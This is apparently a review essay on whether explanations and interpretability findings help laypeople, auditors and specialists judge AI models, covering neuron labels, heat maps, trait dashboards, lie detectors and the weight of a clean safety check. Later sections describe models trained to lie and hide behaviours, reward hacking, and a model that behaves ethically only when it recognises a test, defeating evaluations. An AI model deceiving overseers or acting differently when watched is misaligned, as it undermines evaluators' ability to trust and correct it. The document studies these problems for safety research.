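People found fewer errors when the errors were more varied. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to review ten solutions each to school maths problems. There were nine types of planted error, including missing steps and wrong units. People who saw the steps as ordinary text found 73.5% of the errors. The figure was 80.6% for those who could move through the steps one at a time, with key numbers highlighted in colour, and 85.6% for those who saw the steps as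 a diagram. People with the diagram were also faster, taking 58 seconds per problem instead of 65.

These rates probably overstate how well people would do in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues drew their materials from a set in which nine out of ten solutions contained an error, and participants knew their job was to find errors. Someone who suspects every solution will catch many mistakes under these conditions, but would reject many right answers from a chatbot that is usually correct.

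Most of these results fit a theory by Fok and Weld, cited by Lim and colleagues, who argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. Lim and colleagues add that people will verify it only if the effort is low enough. Explanations of school arithmetic meet both conditions when the steps are short and clearly laid out. Explanations of engineering entrance exam problems meet neither for most readers, and a summary that skips the calculations makes the answers even harder to verify.

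The theory has not yet been tested directly, because the experiments with easy problems differed from those with hard ones in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues also gave everyone some form of steps, so their results do not show whether people would have caught as many errors by doing the calculations themselves. Fernandes and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to a direct test. People would do the same kind of task throughout, but they could check only some of the answers, with one click, using a calculator or a search engine. If another group saw only the answers, the experiment would show whether steps help people catch errors and whether that help depends on being able to check the answers.

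## What do people conclude from heat maps, labelled features and dashboards?

Heat maps, labelled features and dashboards come from calculations on the model itself, unlike reasoning traces. They can look like instrument readings, but someone has to turn the numbers into colours or words before laypeople can use them, and the result can mislead. Few experiments have tested whether these displays help laypeople judge a model better. Most of the evidence is about how accurate the displays are and how much people like or trust them.

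### How an internal pattern gets its name

Researchers call one position in a language model's internal lists of numbers a neuron, and a weighted combination of positions a direction. In many recent studies, they look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild each list from a small number of directions. In each case, researchers start with a value that rises and falls without knowing what it stands for.

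Researchers usually name a pattern inside a model by collecting the inputs that raise its value most and proposing a label that fits those inputs. They can then test the label on new inputs, and finally change the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the label.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron's label can fit the examples it was based on but fail on other text. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. But among about 59,000 sentences from Wikipedia, those that activated the same neuron most strongly began with a date. In novels, the strongest examples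 described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Even for the Quora questions, the label was a guess. Many of them also contained the phrase "What is the meaning behind", so the neuron might have responded to the phrase and not to songs. People are quick to see patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything.

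| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Sentences picked at random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Researchers found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons. One likely reason is that BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences that score highest in any direction tend to resemble one another. A list of similar examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the pattern they share. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about how readable single neurons are.

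Testing a label on new inputs can expose such mistakes, but only if the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. More Quora questions would probably have confirmed the "song titles" label. The test also has to check both whether the pattern is ever active when the concept is absent and whether it is ever inactive when the concept is present. A list of the strongest examples cannot reveal the second kind of error. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked for both kinds in labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect expected from their labels.

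Sparse autoencoders can introduce another loss because they only approximately rebuild the original list of numbers. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced a model's activity with the rebuilt version and measured how well the model then predicted text. From this they calculated a limit on how badly the original model could be predicting. The limits were informative for three models. In one of them, Llama-3-8B, informative limits were easier to obtain in later layers, partly because the autoencoder rebuilt the activity there more accurately. The method tests whether the features together preserve enough of the model's predictions, but it doesn't test whether the features are named correctly.

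The last step, changing the pattern, matters because a pattern can carry information about something without having much effect on what the model does. The title *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states this distinction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. (This is not the Chen team that made the videos about language models.) They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a known property from a model's internal numbers, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model LLaMa2Chat-13B.

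The probes that read these properties most accurately are not necessarily the best guide to what drives the model's behaviour. In test conversations, the most accurate probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. When the researchers used them to alter the model's activity, its answers changed as expected for 80% to 93% of the questions. Another set of probes was right slightly less often, 91% to 96% of the time, but changed the answers as expected for 93% to 100% of the questions.

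Even when a pattern's label is accurate, changing the pattern can also have effects that nobody would guess from the label. The model's first answer included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to "low", the model falsely answered that no direct flights were available.

A label on a screen rarely comes with an account of how researchers checked it. A layperson who sees only the word "rabbit" cannot tell whether researchers glanced at ten examples or also subtracted the pattern from the model's internal state, as Anthropic did.

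### What the colours on a heat map mean

A heat map scores each part of the input, without requiring labels for the model's internal patterns. One common method for images calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting map shows which parts of the input influence the output, but not how the model uses them.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used a heat map of a circuit board that a model had checked for defects. A bright yellow area around a connector meant that the connector strongly influenced the model's assessment. It did not show whether anything was wrong with the connector, or what. The model could produce a yellow patch there whether it had spotted a missing component or been misled by a shadow.

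Some heat maps don't reliably reflect what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This leaves a classifier unable to recognise objects, so a map of what mattered to its decision ought to change. Some methods' maps did change, but others, including those from a method called guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the layers near the output became random, and still traced the outlines of objects much as an ordinary edge-detecting filter would.

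Heat maps are easy to misread. When a map neatly outlines a bird in a photograph labelled "bird", the outline may come mostly from the photograph and would then look much the same if the model could no longer recognise birds. Viewers, including those with technical training, can easily conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape. One test is whether the map changes when the model loses what it learned. If it barely changes, that is a good reason not to use it as an explanation, though a map that does change can still misrepresent what the model learned.

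Heat maps can still be useful when they direct people to something they can check. In one study, heat maps raised factory inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on good and faulty boards) from 88.6% to 96.3%. That study was cited in the written explanation that Truss and colleagues showed with the circuit board. An inspector who sees a yellow patch can examine the board, but someone looking at a coloured map of an essay or a medical scan may have nothing comparable to examine.

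### Putting explanation charts into words

Many of these charts are hard to read, so developers have begun to add text written by a language model. Truss and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their 128 participants rated seven displays, including the circuit board, a text with coloured words, and charts of what influenced predictions about credit or heart attacks. Everyone rated each display twice, once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once without.

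On five-point scales, the text raised people's agreement that they understood how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven displays. An earlier study with 63 people and explanations by GPT-4o had similar results. But the researchers didn't measure accuracy or reliance. They didn't ask people to answer questions about what a chart meant, predict what the model would do, or decide whether to accept its output.

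The researchers' analysis linked almost all of the increase in trust to the increase in felt understanding. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or may have sounded logical enough to give them an illusion of understanding. People who saw the text spent only about 5% longer on each page, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more to read, so some may have skimmed the text or spent less time looking at the chart.

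The researchers had also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements in the text where it could, and to present the chart as a tool to support decisions. The circuit board explanation told people how much heat maps had helped inspectors. Those figures were not in the chart, and they gave people another reason to trust the system. If the figures were relevant, the extra trust was reasonable. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of promoting the system from the effect of making the chart clearer. It also included no poorly performing models, so it cannot show whether trust would have stayed low when it should.

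It is also unclear how well the results apply to laypeople. Truss and colleagues excluded people with doctorates, but 59% of their participants said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly, a surprisingly high share for people recruited online. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, though the results were similar among those who did. Participants with less experience of such tools reported larger gains in understanding and trust.

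Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but their judges were language models, not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used a forecasting model's SHAP scores to explain its forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same two language models then judged the forecasts, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes with only the underlying numbers.

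The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In one, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was, and were right 39% of the time with explanations and 42% without. In another, they predicted how the forecast would change if its inputs changed, and were right 58% of the time with explanations and 53% without. The margins of error are wide enough that the explanations could have helped modestly, so "without usefulness" is a little too strong.

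Lukassen and colleagues also tested explanations written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.90 with one for the wrong week and 3.95 with one for the right week. They conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. That is possible, but the increases were small, and the effect of the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance. In the experiment where participants estimated the size of a forecast's error, adding an explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

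The clearest effect appeared when the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's input, making past electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The explanations accurately described how the model used these numbers but did not indicate that they were strange. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
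| Reliable forecasts judged reliable | 95% | 98% |
| Unreliable forecasts judged reliable | 70% | 85% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −1.08 | −1.58 |

The last two rows apply the usual formulas to the published rates. With an explanation, the judges detected 15% of the unreliable forecasts, compared with 30% without one. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. The judges' ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones barely changed, but they set a lower threshold for accepting one, as in the hypothetical example of 100 answers.

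Language models may react to fluent text differently from people, and these two were partly judging their own writing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond, but it does give a reason to run the same test with them.

### A chatbot's guesses about its user

By late 2026, only three published studies appear to have shown laypeople real internal measurements of a language model. They had 345 participants in total, and one team ran two of them. All three started with a concept and looked for a matching direction inside the model, so none tested features that researchers had found first and named afterwards, such as Anthropic's "rabbit". The public tools for browsing such features are mainly for people with a technical background.

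The earliest of the three, a dashboard by Chen and colleagues, showed LLaMa2Chat's estimates of the user's age group, gender, education level and socioeconomic status beside the conversation. It gave a confidence percentage for each estimate and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could also pin a value, such as "male" for gender, and have the model answer again.

Nineteen people asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, the dashboard without controls, and the dashboard with controls. They were not very typical users, since sixteen were students or researchers and most had a background in science or technology.

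After six turns of conversation, the displayed guesses about age, gender and education matched what people had said about themselves 78% of the time. The probes were much more accurate on the invented conversations used to develop them. Averaged over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

Some wrong guesses on the dashboard were apparently the chatbot's own errors, which the display reported correctly. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. Comparing the guesses with people's own descriptions therefore measured how accurately the chatbot had classified its users, but could not show how faithfully the dashboard reported the chatbot's internals.

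Trust rose in some cases and fell in others. Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right. This makes some sense for advice on clothes, but it would be a poor reason to believe the chatbot on other subjects, because a model can guess a user's age correctly and still be wrong about history. One participant found it "very reassuring" that chatbots, like people, form assumptions about whoever they are talking to, but this similarity is weak evidence that the assumptions are harmless.

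Trust often fell when people discovered stereotyping. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, many by using the controls. One set socioeconomic status to "low", asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and got eight days. Three people received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who got better answers this way said it felt as if the chatbot had been keeping information from her.

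This loss of trust was better founded than the gain, because participants changed one setting and compared the answers instead of relying on the label. This is a simple version of the test researchers use to check whether a pattern affects behaviour. A display without controls would have given participants much less evidence. Still, the findings come mainly from interviews with a small group, and the study had no independent measure of how much each person should have trusted the chatbot.

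### Readings of a chatbot's character

The other two studies showed people readings of the chatbot's own traits. To find a direction for empathy, the researchers instructed a model to answer the same questions with empathy and without it, averaged its internal activity for each kind of answer, and subtracted one average from the other. They then measured how far the model's activity in a new conversation pointed the same way:

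s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here v is the direction for the trait, a is the model's activity just before it replies, and s is the score. A positive score suggests empathy and a negative one its opposite. But the direction captures whatever differed between the two sets of answers, which may not be exactly what people mean by "empathy". In one set of instructions, the unempathetic model was told to focus only on facts, so the resulting direction might partly reflect how factual an answer is.

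In Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn's *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half then saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits before talking to it. The researchers had checked the trait scores by writing instructions that asked for different levels of each trait. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and 34% for hallucination. These last two were among the three traits chosen for their relevance to safety, yet the chart showed them like the others, as percentages with no sign of how uncertain they were.

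After using their chatbots, people who had seen the chart trusted them more than those who had not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but this is doubtful because the group that saw it had reported somewhat higher trust beforehand, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. The initial difference may well have come from the random assignment.

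People rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but it had no clear effect on what they did. They revised their instructions about as often as the other group, ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The task may have been too easy, since most people's instructions would probably produce a reasonable support chatbot without the chart.

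The team's later study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), was larger and tested people's judgement. The 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted six of its traits, talked to it for ten minutes, and then rated the traits again. Everyone did this first without a chart. The second time, one group still had no chart, another saw a chart based only on the instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message and flagged the largest swings.

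The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the internal scores. People with either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to those scores than people without one. People with the changing chart gave ratings closer to the average score over the conversation than people with the fixed chart, by a similar amount.

Karny and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but they compared people's ratings with the same scores that the charts displayed. Someone who remembered the chart would seem well calibrated even if the chart were wrong. The researchers reply that people had to combine many readings over a whole conversation, not copy one. That makes the task harder, but the scores are still not an independent check on people's ratings. The result is good evidence that ordinary people can read and use such a display, but much weaker evidence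 that it helped them judge the chatbot.

The researchers tried to validate the scores. The scores closely followed the trait levels they had requested in test instructions, and three people who rated a sample of those instructions were off by only about one point in ten on average. But these people rated the instructions, not the replies that participants received. In the session without a display, participants' ratings moved further from the scores after talking to the chatbot. Its pleasant tone may have misled them, or they may have noticed something the scores didn't capture.

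In the study, trust rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale among people who never saw a chart, and did not rise among those who did. The researchers report no direct comparison between the groups, and an increase in only one of them doesn't establish that they differed. The results are tentative, but they would fit the idea that the readings kept people from becoming overconfident. The researchers also didn't ask how safe people thought the chatbot was, although the chart included toxicity and sycophancy.

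Two participants' experiences show why an independent check matters. One asked about retirement savings and found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", which matched a sharp fall in its empathy score. Another asked for advice on making friends and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score stayed negative throughout. That participant had looked at the chart but decided to judge the replies by reading them. The study counts this as a large error, and it may have been one, but the replies did read as supportive. Nobody rated the conversation without seeing the scores, so it is unclear whether the participant or the chart was wrong.

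## How much confidence in safety can a finding about internals justify?

An accurate finding about a chatbot's internals can still be weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. To judge whether someone is falsely reassured, we need to know how much reassurance the finding supports. Suppose a company announces that its researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to deception, that the pattern stayed inactive while they tested a new model, and that the model is therefore safe. Even if the researchers are right about the pattern and the test, the model could still be dangerous.

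### From a pattern to a safety claim

The company's conclusion depends on at least six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The pattern exists | It appears in new examples of deception and not in comparable honest answers |
| Its name is right | It responds to deception and not to something that often accompanies it, such as fiction about liars |
| It causes the behaviour | Changing the pattern changes the behaviour as predicted |
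| It covers other forms of the behaviour | It also appears in kinds of deception that played no part in finding it |
| Its silence means absence | Researchers have measured how often it stays inactive in models with confirmed problems |
| All this holds in deployment | The results hold under conditions like those of real use |

Short accounts tend to report that the pattern exists and what researchers call it, since that is the interesting part. Some also describe an intervention, as Anthropic did when it subtracted the "rabbit" activity. The claims about coverage, silence and deployment are easier to leave out because researchers often have little to report about them, but the conclusion that a model is safe depends most on these claims.

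*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, says that any account of what a pattern inside a model does is a hypothesis, and that specialists too have commonly made the mistake of presenting such hypotheses as conclusions. The hardest test it describes is to use the account to solve a practical problem better than simpler methods do, on tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method. At the time of the review, interpretability tools had not passed this test consistently.

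It is harder to confirm that a pattern inside a model should be named "deception" than that one should be named "rabbit". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and that model is probably closer to the opossum. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions to tell a story. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case its false statement is not a lie. If researchers find a pattern using examples like these, "deception" may be the wrong name for it.

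Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a detector misses strategic deception. Existing detectors may work, but nobody can yet demonstrate that they do.

Whether an internal pattern has to cause a behaviour depends on how people want to use it. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. A signal that reliably accompanies cheating is enough for an alarm. But the paper's title, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), implies more than that, because it says the models know they are cheating. To explain why a model cheated, researchers would also need to change the signal and test whether the cheating changes.

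The most direct test of coverage, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), had a discouraging result. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, and compares two kinds. For prompted lies, the researchers told models to answer trivia questions falsely, after checking that the models knew the answers. For trained lies, they built 13 models that had hidden behaviours and denied them. They trained one of these models to assume that the user was a woman. It translated a user's sentences about a trip to a bakery into French with feminine word forms, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

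Cooney and colleagues tested two detectors that used internal activity and one that used the probabilities a model gave to its possible answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.50. The three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies but between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained lies. A fourth detector, an AI system that read the reasoning traces, scored 0.82 on trained lies. It scored that high partly because the researchers had confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the same traces, so every tested model's belief appeared in its traces.

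A regular behaviour need not have a single internal cause, so there may be no single pattern to find. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can use the same tactic repeatedly without any internal component that represents it, because each move comes from a separate search. They doubt that language models work in exactly this way.

To measure how often a lie detector misses lies, researchers need models that are known to lie. This makes the test circular because, as Cooney and colleagues explain, proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that someone can already expose in some other way. The miss rate is unknown for all other lies, which are the ones people would most need a detector to catch.

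Deployment adds further uncertainty because researchers have no examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that worry them most, so they have to extrapolate from models with planted flaws. A model that never lies can also be unsafe. Cooney and colleagues note that an honest model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Models can also do harm through ordinary mistakes.

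### What a clean result is worth

Even a well-tested check can mislead readers who don't know how often it misses problems. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of new models have a hidden problem, and that a check wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem and 900 do not.

| | Check that catches 60% of problems | Check that catches 20% of problems |
|---|---|---|
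| Models with the problem that pass | 40 | 80 |
| Models without the problem that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passes has the problem | about 4.5% | about 8.6% |
| Chance that a flagged model has the problem | about 57% | about 31% |

The general formula for the chance of a problem after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance of a problem before the check, d is the share of problems the check catches, and f is the share of models without the problem that it wrongly flags. A clean result from the better check cuts the chance from 10% to 4.5%, while a clean result from the worse check barely changes it. The company could truthfully announce a clean scan in either case, and a reader told only that could not tell which check it had used. Learning the false-alarm rate would not help, because it is the same for both checks.

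How much the difference between the two checks matters depends on the decision. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that a test of an interpretability method is ambiguous unless researchers specify the prior chance, the information people see, the actions open to them and how each outcome is scored. Suppose a hospital will use a model only if the chance of a hidden problem is below 5%. It should use the model after a clean result from the better check, but not after one from the worse check. A hospital with a 15% limit would use the model even without a check, so a check could help it only by raising an alarm.

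The chance that a model had the problem before the check matters as much as the quality of the check. If half of all models had the problem, the chance after a clean result would be about 30% with the better check and 46% with the worse one. Nobody knows the proportion for released models, so people who start with different opinions about AI can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same check.

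The worse check is realistic, since its balanced accuracy would be about 0.58, within the range that Cooney and colleagues found for trained lies. The better check would score about 0.78, slightly below the range for prompted lies. This comparison is rough because the researchers scored single answers rather than whole models. A check with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, like the weakest of the detectors they tested, would leave the chance of a problem at 10% after a clean result.

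A modest error in measuring a detector's accuracy can change how much safety a clean result implies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their detector caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. If the chance of a problem were 10% before the test, a clean result would lower it to about 2.9%, instead of the 0.4% implied by the original figure. The corrected detector is still useful, but someone who relied on the original figure would have underestimated the remaining risk roughly sevenfold.

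### What researchers expect from interpretability

Some leading researchers once hoped for much more certainty than this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers who could look inside models might be able to block every trick for extracting dangerous information from them. Currently, developers can find such tricks only by trial and error.

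The usual argument for studying an AI system's internals is that a deceptive system could tell people what they want to hear much more easily than it could fake its internal processes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains that he now thinks it holds outputs to a stricter standard than internals. Current tools for reading internals also make errors, so he expects that neither studying internals nor studying outputs will give highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) for AI far more capable than people. He isn't very confident in this forecast, because a breakthrough could change the methods.

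Researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a model may have missed one, and it's unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, developers could run only that part. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model it covered.

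In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, after disappointing progress. They saw partial successes, such as finding the causes of some worrying behaviour, but near-complete understanding seemed "far out of reach". They now choose practical tasks and measure whether a method helps. They warn that a task can be too easy. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly states its intention to lie could score very well on a test but fail on strategic deception.

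*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, from trying to fully explain how models work toward research likely to help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. Lindsey presents the shift as a response to urgent needs, not as a judgment that full understanding is impossible. The update is evidence that Anthropic finds interpretability useful for safety work, but not that the company can read a model's internals well enough to certify the model as safe.

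These statements are less independent than they look. Nanda co-wrote the two Google DeepMind documents and the 2025 review, and Lindsey also co-wrote the review. But all of these researchers have spent years on this work and would gain from overstating its power, which gives their caution some weight. The concern also extends beyond their teams. *Position: Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes growing worry that much interpretability research has had little practical effect, and proposes judging findings by whether they enable concrete decisions.

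Cooney and colleagues frame the disagreement as two hopes for lie detectors. The "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods. The "weak hope", which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if they respond to misbehaviour in general and not specifically to lies. The company in the opening example needs at least the strong hope to be true, but most published findings support only the weak one.

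### Where internal evidence adds something

The best argument for using internal evidence is that the alternatives may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of a model's computation shows up in its text, people who read only the text will catch fewer problems. That would increase the need for internal methods without making them more accurate.

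Findings about internals have already corrected one misleading result. Google DeepMind recounts that Anthropic's standard tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model's internals, but that was enough to show that the 0% was not a sign of safety. The 8% is less certain because, as Google DeepMind notes, it is difficult to verify in such experiments that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

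*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which produces explanations that anyone can read. One language model learns to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a third learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description scores. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so.

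Faithfulness is a problem for the readable text too. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, so a fluent sentence about what Claude "believed" could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

Internal evidence can also reveal problems that don't show in a model's answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model's failure to answer dangerous questions was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Single neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than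 simpler classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In each of these cases, researchers found a problem or a reason to doubt a reassuring result. Either is easier than showing that a model has no problems, because one well-confirmed discovery is enough. The invented example has the same asymmetry, since an alarm from the better check raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 57%, while a clean result lowers it only to 4.5%.

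Passing several checks can still justify more confidence than passing one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. If a model passes both of the invented checks, and the checks miss problems independently of each other, the chance of a problem falls to about 3.8%. If the worse check catches only problems that the better one also catches, passing it adds almost no confidence. Nanda values internal methods partly because their mistakes may differ from those of methods that read a model's text. An announcement that a model passed several checks is therefore much more informative if it states whether they tend to miss the same problems.

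## Do auditors and specialists judge these explanations better?

A specialist who reads that a model passed an internal check would know to ask how often the check misses problems. People who build models, apply them in their own field or audit them might therefore be harder to mislead than laypeople. Few controlled studies have tested professional AI safety auditors, so the evidence is thin and comes mostly from stand-ins, such as data scientists, law students, and teams searching for a flaw that colleagues had planted. In two of the main experiments, participants judged whether a whole model was fit to use, which is closer to judging its safety than accepting or rejecting one answer is.

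### Training in machine learning

Data scientists build and test models for a living, and many use charts that show how much each input affects a model's predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists work with these charts and surveyed 197. Many trusted the charts too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Training in machine learning therefore does not prevent misplaced trust, but the study did not measure how much training reduces it, because it had no comparison group of laypeople.

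*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports more encouraging results from interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners. Most used an explanation tool successfully to answer questions about a model. But they struggled with background concepts such as the chance of an outcome before seeing the evidence. That chance also affects how much confidence a clean safety check justifies. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need well-designed tutorials.

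*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes early signs that people familiar with computing differed from others in how understandable they found an explanation and how much confidence it gave them. In a follow-up study, *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues showed people with and without a background in AI several robots that explained their moves, some in words and one only in numbers.

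Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to see numbers as a sign of logical processing and thought the numbers might help find faults, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. People without an AI background tended to assume that a robot must be intelligent if they could not follow its output.

This contrasts with the research on irrelevant neuroscience, in which experts were not misled, possibly because they were reading about their own field and could see that the extra detail explained nothing. People with AI training may recognise the kind of number a robot displays but still be unable to tell from it whether the robot chose well. Specialists are in a similar position when they read explanations of a language model's internals, since they can know how a feature is computed without knowing whether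 its name is right.

### Expertise in the decision itself

A judge or a doctor may know little about machine learning but a lot about what makes a good decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such knowledge protects people from a misleading explanation. They recruited 47 law students who reported at least some familiarity with bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. The students overwhelmingly agreed that a model for this task should not use race or gender. Their top choices for what it should use were past jail terms and missed court dates.

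The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted included. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
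| Explanation mentioning race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation mentioning none of these | 70% |
| Explanation mentioning jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's decisions at least 97% of the time. An explanation can predict a biased model's decisions this well without mentioning race, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

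Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference as large as 9.1% versus 88% is very unlikely to be chance. The students' reasons also fit the result, since most depended on whether race and gender appeared.

The students compared the explanation's reasoning with their own idea of good reasoning, as intrinsic trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense requires, and mostly judged it correctly. Their mistake was to assume that the model had reasoned as the explanation described. They could use their legal knowledge to find flaws in the stated reasoning, but not to check whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

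Six other students could ask an explanation tool questions about the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. The result is promising, but six people are too few to show how well this approach works.

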